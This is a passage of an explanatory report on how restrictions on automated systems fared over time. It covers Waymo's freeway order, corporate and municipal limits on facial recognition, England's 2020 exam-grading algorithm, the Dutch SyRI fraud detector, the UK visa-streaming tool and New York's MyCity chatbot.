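On city streets, however, the comparison is relevant to the harm a full suspension would have caused. Waymo was giving more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County before its planned expansion to San Diego, according to CBS News. If even half of the claimed advantage is real, moving those trips to human drivers would probably cause more injuries. The freeway order stopped only the trips on which the DMV had found an imminent hazard.

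It also kept Waymo in business in its home state. Waymo still collects fares and gains experience in traffic, though not with driverless freeway travel. Cruise could also test with safety drivers, but it no longer had a driverless service to fund that testing or show improvement. Waymo can probably afford to wait a long time for freeway access, so an exit like Cruise's is unlikely. The disadvantage is that Waymo has less reason to hurry.

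A narrow restriction would have suited Cruise less well, even if the 2026 rules had existed in 2023. The DMV can only restrict a specific hazard if it can identify it, and it relies on the company for much of the information it needs to do so. The DMV accused Cruise of misrepresenting this kind of information.

Waymo's second November recall raises doubt about whether the DMV's latest restriction covers the right roads. Police direct traffic by hand far more often at city junctions than on freeways, so the restriction does not contain the fault behind that recall. The DMV could go further without waiting for another incident, because its rules let it immediately suspend cars whose driving system is under an open federal recall. All of Waymo's driverless cars are now under such a recall until the company completes the fixes.

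## Police and commercial facial recognition: moratoria, bans and returns since 2020

Some limits on facial recognition date from 2019 and 2020. Unlike California's recent freeway order against Waymo, they are old enough to show what happens to a restriction after public attention fades.

Facial recognition software converts a picture of a face into a set of numbers, called a template, and compares that template with others. A phone that unlocks for its owner makes a single comparison. Police usually run a one-to-many search, which compares a suspect's picture with a whole database of pictures, such as arrest photos. In a live system, cameras scan everyone who passes, and the software alerts officers when a face resembles someone on a watchlist.

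Critics object that false matches can lead to wrongful arrests, that many systems have made more mistakes with women and people with darker skin, and that the technology lets the authorities track people who have done nothing wrong. Better software reduces the mistakes but makes tracking easier, so it answers only some of these objections.

### The company pledges of June 2020

After a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, protests spread across the United States. Between 8 and 11 June, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each announced voluntary limits on their facial recognition business.

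| | IBM | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 8 June 2020 | 10 June 2020 | 11 June 2020 |
| What it gave up | "General purpose" facial recognition and analysis software | Police use of its Rekognition software | Sales to US police departments |
| When the limit would end | No end announced | After one year, later "until further notice" | When a national law "grounded in human rights" exists |
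| Main exceptions | Systems that are not "general purpose" | Finding trafficking victims and missing people | Police outside the United States |
| Latest known state | No general product, but a UK government contract until 2028 | In force in the May 2026 terms | In force in current product rules |

#### IBM

IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to Congress that the company "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software", according to Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020). Krishna also opposed anyone's use of the technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. Because the statement covered only "general purpose" software, IBM could still build a system for a particular customer.

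IBM was working on police databases again within months. Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database* reported that the company would supply a platform for British police to search their records, including for biometric matches. The matching algorithm was part of the existing Police National Database, so IBM was providing access to facial recognition but not the technology itself.

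IBM agreed to a much larger contract in 2023. According to Wilding's *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, the company would build a £54.7 million platform for the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, to match fingerprints first, then faces for immigration, and finally faces for law enforcement. The contract runs until 27 June 2028, according to the Home Office's *Biometric Matcher Platform and associated Services* (2023).

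IBM denied breaking its pledge. A spokesman, Imtiaz Mufti, told Wilding that the platform compares suspects with stored photos and fingerprints and cannot take in video, which a system would typically need to pick faces out of a crowd. Campaigners replied that the platform runs one-to-many searches. In September 2020, IBM had described one-to-many systems as the type most likely to be used for mass surveillance and racial profiling.

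IBM's defence fits the exact wording of the 2020 letter, since a platform built for one ministry is not a general-purpose product. It is harder to reconcile with what the company said in September 2020 about which systems were dangerous. TechSpot found from web archives that Krishna's post about the letter disappeared from IBM's website in early 2022. Bids for the Home Office contract were due that May. The timing suggests a link, but companies also delete old posts for routine reasons.

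#### Amazon

Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, its image analysis service, saying it hoped this "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules". It exempted organisations that use the software to rescue trafficking victims and reunite missing children with their families. In May 2021, weeks before the moratorium was due to end, Amazon extended it until further notice, according to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). Computer Weekly noted that Amazon did not explain the extension.

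The moratorium is still in the service terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Amazon last updated those terms on 11 May 2026, so the moratorium has lasted at least 2,161 days. It applies only when "police departments" use the face comparison feature in criminal investigations, and it exempts searches for missing people of any age.

It has never been clear which agencies count as police departments under Amazon's moratorium. Amazon did not answer when reporters asked in June 2020 whether it applied to federal agencies, according to an AP report carried by Courthouse News. Another clause in the current terms sets rules for "law enforcement agencies" that use face comparison in criminal investigations. They must have a trained person check each identification before acting on it, disclose their use publicly, and get independent review before keeping a person under sustained surveillance, except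 in emergencies. These rules would have little purpose if the moratorium covered every agency that investigates crime. Amazon may intend to let some agencies use the feature, or it may be keeping the rules ready for when the moratorium ends.

In January 2024 a Justice Department list of AI projects showed that the FBI was using Rekognition. Amazon told FedScoop that it had not relaxed the moratorium, that Rekognition has many features unrelated to faces, and that nothing in the department's disclosure indicated a violation. The answer is plausible but did not settle whether the moratorium would stop the FBI from comparing faces.

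Amazon has denied a claim by a former employee, Charles Forrest, that it sold Rekognition's face recognition to British police. Its executives said they had kept the moratorium worldwide, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*.

A November 2026 report concerned a military customer, which the moratorium does not cover. Israel's army uploaded 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud in early 2024 to analyse images of Palestinians, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*, which cited The Guardian. Amazon's cloud business replied that it could not see what customers run on its systems, according to Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*. If so, Amazon must rely heavily on police customers to obey the moratorium,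 or on outsiders to report those who do not. Microsoft similarly relied on journalists to learn what Unit 8200 was storing on Azure.

#### Microsoft

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised not to sell facial recognition to US police departments "until we have a national law in place, grounded in human rights" (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*). He added that Microsoft had no such customers at the time (Los Angeles Times, 2020, *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police*), so the company gave up possible future sales but did not withdraw the software from any police department.

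Microsoft's current guidance for developers requires anyone who sets up its face service to agree that it will not be used by or for a US police department. Microsoft also bars police everywhere from using live facial recognition on body or dashboard cameras to identify people on the street. The company had earlier refused a California police department's request to do this, according to Biometric Update.

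Public bodies can still get permission to search for missing people, respond to an emergency that threatens someone's life, or identify an adult suspect already in custody if the law specifically authorises it and the country's courts are independent. These bodies could include foreign police forces.

Congress has never passed the law that Amazon hoped for and Microsoft demanded. *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026) reports that in September 2026 some members revived a proposal to require federal agencies to get explicit authorisation from Congress for their biometric systems. Amazon and Microsoft thus give up little by keeping their promises and have no deadline for reconsidering them. American police could still buy from specialists such as Clearview AI and NEC, which made no comparable pledge, so the three announcements probably reduced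 the choice of suppliers more than the number of searches.

### City and state bans

A city or state ban applies to the police themselves, whichever company they buy from. It is also easier to reverse, because elected officials have to defend it when crime rises.

| Place | Began | What it covered | What became of it | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 2019 | All city departments, including police | Apparently still in force | About 7 years |
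| California | 1 January 2020 | Police body cameras | Expired on 1 January 2023 | 1,096 days |
| New Orleans | December 2020 | City police | Council allowed use for listed crimes from July 2022 | About 19 months |
| Virginia | 1 July 2021 | Local and campus police | State allowed use on conditions from 1 July 2022 | 365 days |

#### New Orleans

New Orleans banned facial recognition after its police admitted hiding their use of it from the City Council for years, according to the privacy group EPIC (2022). The ban also covered most automatic licence plate readers and devices that imitate mobile phone masts to locate phones.

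Mayor LaToya Cantrell and the police superintendent, Shaun Ferguson, led the push to bring back police use of facial recognition in New Orleans. Council member Eugene Green introduced the ordinance, and a number of civic groups supported it, according to Myers in *New Orleans reinstates police use of facial recognition, reversing earlier ban*. Dave (2022) reported that developers had increased their lobbying against such bans across the country. The Security Industry Association, a trade body, presented New Orleans as part of a national change of mind in *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022), and pointed out that the city led the country in murders halfway through 2022.

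Dave reported that homicides over the previous two years were 67% higher than in the two years before. The ban took effect only in 2021, so part of that increase came while police could still use the software. The increase was an urgent problem for the city, but the figures did not show that the ban had caused it or that facial recognition would solve it.

On 21 July 2022, council member Lesli Harris asked the police whether they had any evidence that the tool had made a difference before the ban. "You have no data sitting here today telling me that this actually works," she said, according to WWL-TV. The department's earlier secrecy may be one reason nobody had figures. The American Civil Liberties Union of Louisiana argued that there was no evidence facial recognition would reduce violence, according to Insurance Journal (2022). That was a fair criticism of the police's case, but it did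 not prove the software useless in individual investigations.

The New Orleans City Council voted 4–2 to replace its ban on police use of facial recognition with restrictions. Mayor Cantrell, who called the software a "force multiplying tool" in the City of New Orleans' *Mayor Cantrell Praises Passage of Facial Recognition Technology Ordinance* (2022), signed the ordinance a week later. Police could use the software only to investigate 39 types of violent crime and needed a judge's approval, according to Insurance Journal's *New Orleans Mayor OKs Facial Recognition Use for Cops* (2022).

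The new rules produced the records that the council had lacked. Politico examined about a year of them in 2023 and found that most searches failed to identify a suspect and that nearly all concerned Black people. Killings in New Orleans fell steeply from 2023, but they also fell in most large American cities, whatever their rules on facial recognition. The New Orleans police ran too few searches for the software to have accounted for much of the decline.

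The restriction also failed to contain police use. Project NOLA, a non-profit run by a former officer, had installed more than 200 facial recognition cameras at businesses and homes in the city. Until 2025 it sent police live alerts when the cameras detected someone on a list. EPIC called this a clear violation of the 2022 ordinance, which allowed searches in specific violent cases but not live scanning. The council then considered allowing live use. Because the cameras belonged to a private group, police could receive live alerts without buying or running a system that would have needed approval.

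#### Virginia and San Francisco

In 2021, Virginia barred local police from buying or using facial recognition unless a later state law expressly authorised it, and legislators passed such a law the following year. The 2022 law required software that had correctly matched at least 98% of faces in federal tests, with little variation between demographic groups. Police may not use the software to track people in public in real time or cite a match in an affidavit to establish probable cause for a warrant. Virginia's legislators addressed the complaint about accuracy and part of the complaint about tracking, whereas the New Orleans council relied on judges and a list of crimes.

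San Francisco's ban has lasted much longer, though the city also became less hostile to police technology. In March 2024 its voters approved Proposition E, which loosened controls on police cameras and drones. Critics warned that this could allow facial recognition to return, but the general ban stayed in the city code.

San Francisco police could also get around the city's ban by asking other agencies to run facial recognition searches. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that they had done so at least five times since the ban, without getting a match. Five requests in several years suggest that the ban greatly reduced use, but this option may also have made it easier for police to accept the ban than to campaign against it. San Francisco's homicide rate was also far below that of New Orleans, so its officials faced less pressure to show that they were using every tool.

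### South Wales Police and the Court of Appeal

In Britain, a court stopped South Wales Police from scanning faces live but did not ban the technology. The force had tested a system that compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and deleted the data of people who did not match. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner whose face the cameras had probably scanned in Cardiff in 2017 and 2018, sued the force with support from the rights group Liberty.

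On 11 August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for Bridges on three points:

- The rules left officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras, so the interference with privacy had no sufficient legal basis.
- The force's data protection assessment was deficient, because it assumed that the rules already met privacy law.
- The force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, as its equality duty required.

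The judges rejected Bridges's argument that the scanning was disproportionate, and the three defects they did find concerned rules, paperwork and testing. The force could therefore correct them without changing what the cameras did.

The court declared the use unlawful but issued no injunction. The pause that followed is still best classed as compelled, because the force could not lawfully have continued in the same way. In March 2022 the College of Policing, which sets professional standards for police in England and Wales, published guidance on who may be on a watchlist and where forces may use live cameras. The National Physical Laboratory then tested the software that South Wales Police used. The laboratory's 2023 report found no statistically significant difference between demographic groups at the force's usual setting, but more false alerts for Black people when operators lowered the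 match threshold.

By May 2023, less than three years after the ruling, South Wales Police were scanning crowds with facial recognition at a Beyoncé concert in Cardiff. Wilding also reported that the force had resumed use. Unlike Waymo on California's freeways, the force didn't need approval from a court or regulator to resume. The police decided for themselves that they had met the judges' objections, and anyone who disagreed would have had to sue again.

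Live scanning has since spread well beyond South Wales. In August 2025, the Home Office announced ten new camera vans for seven other forces. That December, it opened a consultation on a specific law for facial recognition, which the UK still lacked more than five years after the Bridges ruling.

### Fixed terms and deletion orders

The South Wales pause had no end date. American authorities and litigants have also used two other remedies: a ban for a set number of years and an order to destroy a model.

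#### Rite Aid

From 2012 to 2020, the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops. The software alerted staff when a customer resembled someone the company suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, alleged that Rite Aid never properly tested the system's accuracy and gave it blurry pictures. In one five-day period, one person's entry in the database set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops. Staff followed customers, told them to leave or called the police, and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. The FTC also alleged that false alerts were more likely in shops in mostly Black and Asian areas.

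In December 2023 Rite Aid agreed to a settlement that barred it for five years from using facial recognition for security. It also had to delete the photos it had collected and any algorithms built from them, and tell others who had received the data to do the same. Rite Aid disputed the allegations, saying they concerned a pilot programme, run in a limited number of shops, that it had ended more than three years earlier.

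Rite Aid had already stopped using the system in 2020, so the order did not shut it down but prevented the company from restarting it before about early 2029. If Rite Aid used any automated biometric security system after that, it would need a programme of testing and monitoring, and would have to stop if it could not control the risks to customers. These requirements will probably never apply, because Rite Aid went bankrupt a second time and closed its last shops in October 2025.

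#### What an end date changes

An open-ended pause continues until someone decides to end it, and that decision attracts criticism. Amazon has not had to defend its moratorium since 2021, but lifting it would attract press coverage. A fixed-term pause, by contrast, ends unless someone extends it.

California legislators limited their ban on facial recognition in police body cameras to three years to get it passed. It lapsed on 1 January 2023 because they did not agree on an extension. Ending it required neither a vote nor evidence that the technology had improved. Microsoft's own rule against live facial recognition on body cameras has no expiry date and still applies to its customers in the state.

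A fixed term helps the people it protects because the company cannot end it early by promising improvements, as OpenAI did in Italy, and the authority does not have to judge whether a fix is good enough. Clearview AI accepted a five-year ban on selling its face search service to public bodies in Illinois when it settled a lawsuit in May 2022, so the state's police should be able to buy the service again from about May 2027, however accurate it is then. The settlement also permanently barred Clearview from selling access to its database to most private companies in the United States.

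#### Everalbum

A company ordered to delete a system cannot simply resume using it, as it could after a moratorium. In January 2021 the FTC announced a settlement that included a deletion order against Everalbum, whose Ever app stored people's photos and grouped them by face. The FTC alleged that the company had told users it would not apply facial recognition without their agreement, but had turned it on by default for most of them. Everalbum had also combined millions of faces from users' photos with public data to train recognition software, which its business arm sold to other companies. It kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them.

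Everalbum had to delete those photos, the face templates it made without consent, and any models it developed with users' pictures. A fine or a pause would have let the company keep the value it gained from the data. The FTC had ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to destroy algorithms in 2019, and in 2022 it imposed the same remedy on the diet company WW over an app that collected children's data.

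Deleting a model is permanent, but it does not stop a company from training another. Everalbum closed the Ever app in August 2020 and continued under the name Paravision, selling facial recognition to businesses. It said a new model released that September used no data from Ever's users. The replacement was therefore on sale before the FTC announced the order, and customers may have noticed little change. Deletion is a strong remedy only when the company cannot easily and lawfully replace the data. Outsiders also cannot easily check that every copy is gone.

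### Facebook: the same technology for other purposes

On 2 November 2021, Meta announced that it would close Facebook's face recognition system and delete the face templates of more than a billion people. The system recognised users in photos and videos and suggested their names for tags. More than a third of Facebook's daily users had turned it on. Meta cited growing public concern and the lack of clear rules. No legal order required the closure, but the company had just paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit under an Illinois law that requires consent for collecting face data.

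Meta deleted the templates but kept DeepFace, the algorithm that had made them, and reserved the option to use facial recognition for narrower purposes such as unlocking an account. The FTC's order required Everalbum to destroy its models as well. Meta could restart more easily because it kept its software.

In October 2024, almost three years after the announcement, Meta began testing facial recognition to detect fraudulent adverts that use celebrities' faces. When its systems flagged a suspect advert, they compared the face with the celebrity's profile pictures. Meta also tested video selfies as a way for people to recover hacked accounts, and promised to delete the face data after each comparison. The first tests excluded Illinois and Texas, which have strict biometric laws, as well as the EU and UK. Meta extended the work to the EU and UK in March 2025.

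Meta has not brought back the original feature. The newer tools compare a face with one person's pictures instead of looking for known faces in everyone's photos, and they protect people from a specific harm. Critics would have found them harder to object to than automatic tagging. They also got users accustomed to facial recognition from Meta again. In February 2026 The New York Times reported that Meta was planning a feature for its smart glasses, known internally as Name Tag, that would identify people the wearer looked at. This would be much closer to what Meta gave up in 2021, and more intrusive, because it could identify people who had not posted a photo that day or were not even using Facebook at the time.

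### New limits in 2025 and 2026

While some American bans were weakening, the EU introduced a broad one. Since 2 February 2025 the AI Act has prohibited police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find certain victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in listed serious crimes. A country must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. The Act also bans building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or CCTV. Searches of recorded footage fall under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which have been postponed.

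Like the limits New Orleans adopted in 2022, the EU's exceptions apply only to listed crimes and require advance approval. But they cover live scanning, which the New Orleans ordinance did not allow. Experience with Project NOLA suggests that European regulators will need to oversee private cameras as closely as police ones.

In the United States, the newest restrictions apply to shops and entertainment venues. Portland, Oregon, has barred most private businesses from using facial recognition in places open to the public since 2021. Erie County in New York State, which includes Buffalo, passed its own ban on business use on 26 May 2026, after the supermarket chain Wegmans disclosed that it was using the technology (Maung, 2026, *Erie County, New York, bans businesses from using facial recognition*).

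New York City may also ban businesses from scanning customers' faces. In August 2026, supporters of a bill to do so announced that they had the backing of Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration and a majority of the City Council, according to *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'* (Lane, 2026). James Dolan, who owns Madison Square Garden, has used facial recognition to keep out lawyers involved in lawsuits against the venue. Because the complaint is about whom the system excludes, it would stand even if the system made no errors, and an accuracy test like Virginia's would not help those lawyers.

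## Government scoring systems ended by protest or litigation

In 2020, governments dropped three systems that graded or sorted people who had no choice about their use. They dropped the one that graded school leavers in England after four days of public anger, the one that sorted people on benefits in the Netherlands after a court ruling, and the one that sorted UK visa applicants before a court could rule. By contrast, a lawyer turned away by Madison Square Garden can go to a concert elsewhere, and nobody had to use New York City's business chatbot, which stayed online for almost two years after reporters exposed its faults.

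### England's exam grades

In March 2020 the UK government cancelled that summer's exams in England because of the coronavirus pandemic. These included GCSEs, which pupils take at about 16, and A levels, which they take at about 18 and which decide most university places. Ministers told the exams regulator, Ofqual, to award grades anyway and keep them broadly in line with earlier years.

Ofqual asked teachers for the grade they thought each pupil would have got, and for a ranking of the pupils in each subject. The predicted grades were generous. Teachers put 37.7% of A-level entries at A or A*, the top two grades, compared with 25.2% awarded those grades the year before, according to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). Ofqual trusted the rankings more, because research suggests that people are better at comparing pupils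 than at predicting their results.

#### From a school's past to a pupil's grade

For a class of ordinary size, Ofqual's model used the ranking and disregarded the teachers' grades. At A level it worked in four steps:

1. It calculated what share of the school's pupils had reached each grade in that subject over the previous three years.
2. It raised or lowered those shares if this year's pupils had better or worse GCSE results than their predecessors.
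3. It gave out the resulting set of grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.
4. It moved some borderline pupils up or down so that the national totals came out as planned.

The second step followed this formula:

*predicted share = past share + match rate × (share expected from this year's GCSE results − share expected from past pupils' GCSE results)*

The match rate is the proportion of pupils with earlier results on record, in either this year's group or past groups, whichever is lower. A school with no such records kept its past share of each grade.

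An example shows the effect on a strong pupil in a weak school. Suppose a school entered 60 pupils for a subject over three years, and six got a B but none got higher. This year it has 20 pupils. Nineteen are like those of earlier years, but the other has GCSE results in the top tenth nationally and takes the place of a pupil from the middle. The teachers rank this pupil first and expect an A*. In Ofqual's illustrative national figures, 36.1% of pupils in the top tenth get an A* and 78.6% get at least an A, compared with 0.5% and 6.7% for pupils in the middle.

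| | A* | A or higher |
|---|---|---|
| School's past share | 0% | 0% |
| Added for the strong pupil's GCSE results | 1.8 points | 3.6 points |
| Predicted share this year | 1.8% | 3.6% |
| The same share in a class of 20 | 0.36 pupils | 0.72 pupils |
| Grades available after rounding | 0 | 1 |

The pupil gets an A. The GCSE results that might have justified an A* made up only a twentieth of the class's record. If two pupils are equally strong, the same arithmetic gives the first an A* and the second a B, before the national adjustment.

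Pupils at the bottom of the ranking faced a similar problem. In Ofqual's example of its method, 4 of a school's 89 past pupils had failed, so the model failed the lowest-ranked of the 35 current pupils, whatever grade the teachers had predicted.

#### Small classes

A school's past results are a poor guide when few pupils take a subject, so Ofqual gave more weight to teachers' grades in small classes. It measured class size as the harmonic mean of the number of pupils entered in the current year and the total entered in past years, an average that stays close to the smaller number. Pupils got their teachers' grades if this figure was below 5, the model's grades if it was above 15, and a blend of the two if it was in between. For example, a class of 8 with 24 past pupils has a harmonic mean of 12, which gave the teachers' grades a weight of 30%.

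If the strong pupil in the example had been in a class of three with nine past pupils, the harmonic mean would have been 4.5 and the pupil would have received the expected A*. *Challenge to Ofqual's exam algorithm*, published by Monckton Chambers, the chambers of a lawyer in a case against the model, described the exemption as covering groups of five or fewer. That is slightly too broad, because a class of five with 15 past pupils still got a quarter of its result from the model.

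Small classes did better because teachers' grades were generous. Such classes are much more common in some subjects than others. About 72% of the schools and colleges offering Latin had too few pupils for any statistical adjustment, compared with 9% for maths. The share of A* grades in Latin was 19 percentage points above Ofqual's prediction, while the share in maths almost exactly matched its prediction.

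The share of grades that were A or A* rose from 43.9% to 48.6% at private schools, which tend to have smaller classes, and from 19.8% to 21.8% at comprehensives, the ordinary state secondary schools. Both rises were about 10% in relative terms, so the private schools' advantage over comprehensives was less striking than it looks from the raw figures. At sixth-form and further education colleges, which often teach large groups, the share barely rose, from 20.5% to 20.8%.

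#### Four days in August

Pupils received their A-level results on Thursday 13 August. The model had lowered 39.1% of the grades teachers had submitted, or about 281,000, and raised 2.2%. Most reductions were by one grade, but 3.5% of all entries fell by two grades or more.

Ofqual defended the model as about as accurate as normal marking. In tests on 2019 results, which left out schools with fewer than ten entries, the model came within one grade for more than 90% of pupils in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. But the tests assumed that teachers had ranked everyone correctly, which nobody could check. A one-grade error could also make a pupil miss a university offer.

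Pupils protested in London, and on 14 August lawyers for Curtis Parfitt-Ford, an 18-year-old from a west London comprehensive, sent Ofqual a formal letter threatening a legal challenge, according to Leigh Day's *Government announces u-turn over A-level grading* (2020). The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, had earlier claimed that relying on teachers "degrades every single exam result". By 17 August Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had chosen teachers' grades, and England followed that afternoon, according to Lough's *U-turn will mean A-level and GCSE teacher grades stand* (2020).

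The government attributed the decision to anomalies that Ofqual had not foreseen and that appeals could not reasonably correct (UK Government's *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades*). Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, apologised for the anguish and for the burden that appeals would have placed on schools (Taylor, *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*, 2020). The withdrawal was voluntary, since no court or other authority had ordered it. Universities were filling their places that week and GCSE results were due on the Thursday, which probably hastened the decision.

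Pupils kept whichever grade was higher, the teachers' or the model's. Nobody lost directly from the reversal, but it allowed the steep rise in grades that Ofqual had tried to prevent. The government also lifted its temporary limits on student numbers, because many more people now met their university offers. Teachers' grades were not necessarily more accurate than the model's, but their errors mostly favoured the pupil.

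When the pandemic disrupted schools again in January 2021, Williamson promised to trust "teachers rather than algorithms" (Whittaker, 2021, *Teacher assessment grades to replace GCSE and A-level exams in 2021*). Exams returned in 2022. Exam boards still use pupils' earlier results to help set grade boundaries, as they did before 2020, but they set them for the whole country, so a pupil who writes a better paper can still get a better grade whatever their school's past results.

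### SyRI, the Dutch fraud detector

Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI) searched Dutch government records for people who might be cheating on benefits, taxes or labour rules. Authorities were already linking records for this purpose in 2005, when they compared water use with the declared living arrangements of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. A specific law covered SyRI from 2014.

A group of public bodies, such as a city and the tax authority, would ask the social affairs minister to run SyRI on a particular area. The system could combine records of work, tax, property, housing, fines and benefits, with names replaced by codes. It gave points for warning signs, with more points for rarer ones. One such sign was that a person on benefits had several lock-up garages and had registered several vehicles in a short time. If the total passed a secret threshold, government analysts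 reviewed the case and could issue a "risk report", meaning that the person deserved investigation. Nobody had to tell the person about the report.

#### The case and the judgment

A broad coalition sued. Privacy First's *SyRI algorithm system banned after court ruling* lists the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, the Civil Rights Protection Platform, Privacy First itself, a foundation for the privacy of psychotherapy clients, and a national council representing people on benefits. The writers Tommy Wieringa and Maxim Februari and the trade union federation FNV also joined. The United Nations' special rapporteur on extreme poverty supported the coalition in court. The case began in March 2018, and the court ruled almost two years later.

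On 5 February 2020 the court ruled that the SyRI law breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and declared that the law had no binding effect (The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). The ruling compelled the system's withdrawal.

The judges objected that nobody outside the government could check SyRI. The state kept the indicators, the scoring model and the data used in each project secret, even from the court. A person wrongly flagged could hardly contest the result without knowing how SyRI had produced it. The judges accepted that fraud was a large enough problem to justify some intrusion, and they rejected the argument that the state had to prove SyRI effective in advance. They also found no sign that SyRI used self-learning software, although the law allowed it.

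Secrecy also prevented the court from settling the complaint about discrimination. The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. The claimants argued that looking for fraud mainly in poor areas uncovers more of it there, which then seems to confirm the areas' reputation. The judges held that there was a risk of bias based on income or immigrant background, and that the law gave them no way to tell whether the safeguards dealt with that risk. They did not find that SyRI had discriminated.

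#### Why the government did not appeal

On 23 April the junior social affairs minister, Tamara van Ark, told parliament in a letter that the government would not appeal. One reason, she admitted, was that SyRI had not proved its worth against fraud. The state's gazette service, Officiële bekendmakingen, published the letter.

The record supports that admission. The authorities had launched only five SyRI projects since 2015. One, in Capelle aan den IJssel, near Rotterdam, produced 41 risk reports, but investigators there did not use them because officials had applied the system incompletely, according to answers to parliamentary questions, also from Officiële bekendmakingen. The government therefore gave up little by accepting the judgment, and might have fought harder for a system that was recovering large sums.

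#### What critics call its successors

In the same letter, van Ark announced plans for a new instrument that would draw on the lessons of SyRI. The court had ruled against the law only "in its current form", so a version with better safeguards remained possible.

Critics were already worried about a different bill, the Data Processing by Partnerships Act (WGS), which some called "Super SyRI". In a May 2020 letter to the cabinet about the bill, *Behandeling wetsvoorstel Wet Gegevensverwerking Samenwerkingsverbanden*, the SyRI coalition recalled that the court had found too few limits on SyRI and no effective protection against abuse. The Dutch technology magazine Computable reported that FNV and the council for people on benefits, both parties to the SyRI case, also opposed the bill.

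The law took effect on 1 March 2025, five years after the judgment. It covers four existing partnerships that combine data to fight organised crime and money laundering or to help people with complex problems, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024). Computable reports that people receive a notice when the partners exchange their data, which they did not under SyRI.

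The WGS therefore resembles SyRI more in method than in purpose. Both let public bodies pool records they collected for other reasons, but the WGS isn't mainly about benefit fraud, and its partnerships predate the law. The coalition had reason to fear that the same kind of profiling would spread to new areas, but describing the WGS as SyRI under a new name goes too far.

In December 2022 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports wrote that Dutch authorities had quietly continued to use a slightly adapted version of SyRI in poor neighbourhoods. If so, residents there may have noticed little difference after the ruling. The judgment struck down only the law behind SyRI, and officials could still use other powers to look for fraud district by district.

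### The UK visa-sorting tool

The Home Office used a "streaming tool" to sort visa applications into green, yellow and red groups. Green applications moved quickly, while red ones got the closest scrutiny. According to Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon racist visa algorithm*, little was known about the criteria except that nationality was one of them.

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a campaign group, took the Home Office to court with help from Foxglove, a legal non-profit that also backed Parfitt-Ford's challenge to the exam grades. According to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), JCWI argued that sorting people by nationality was direct race discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, and that the tool was irrational because its results fed back into it. Applicants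 from countries on a "suspect" list were more likely to be refused, and the Home Office then used the high refusal rates to justify keeping those countries on the list.

This could happen without any difference between applicants. If, hypothetically, officials refused 5% of people after a quick check and 15% after a thorough one, a listed nationality would have three times the refusal rate of an unlisted one. Officials who saw a red rating may also have expected to refuse from the start.

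The Home Office could have defended the tool under the Equality Act, which lets ministers authorise immigration officials to treat some nationalities differently. The case would have depended partly on whether the tool stayed within such an authorisation, but the court never decided this. On 3 August 2020 government lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). Use ended on 7 August. This was a requested pause, because JCWI had already asked the court for an order against the tool.

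The Home Office rejected Foxglove's description of the tool as "speedy boarding for white people", the BBC reported. According to Computer Weekly, the department promised to finish the redesign by 30 October, consider unconscious bias and the use of nationality, and assess the effects on equality and data protection. In the meantime, officials were to rely on personal factors such as previous travel.

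The Home Office later returned to sorting visa applications with software. The successor tool, the Complexity Application Routing Solution, directs applications to caseworkers according to how complicated they appear. It is unclear how much nationality still affects the result. By conceding early, the Home Office avoided a ruling that would have established which uses of nationality were unlawful.

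### New York's MyCity chatbot

In autumn 2023 New York City launched a chatbot on its MyCity website to help business owners understand local rules. In March 2024 the news outlets The Markup and THE CITY found that its answers described illegal acts as legal, including employers taking a cut of their workers' tips, landlords turning away tenants with federal housing vouchers, and shops refusing cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. It also failed to give the correct minimum wage.

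New York City kept its AI chatbot online, as Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot* within days of the first story. Mayor Eric Adams admitted that the chatbot had problems but argued that it needed real-world use to improve, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). The city added a warning not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice, improved some answers, and appeared to limit which questions the chatbot would take.

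Such a warning defeats much of the chatbot's purpose, since a business owner who asks whether something is legal wants an answer they can rely on. A later audit by the New York City Comptroller, the city's financial watchdog, concluded that even after the changes, the chatbot seemed unable to give accurate or consistent information.

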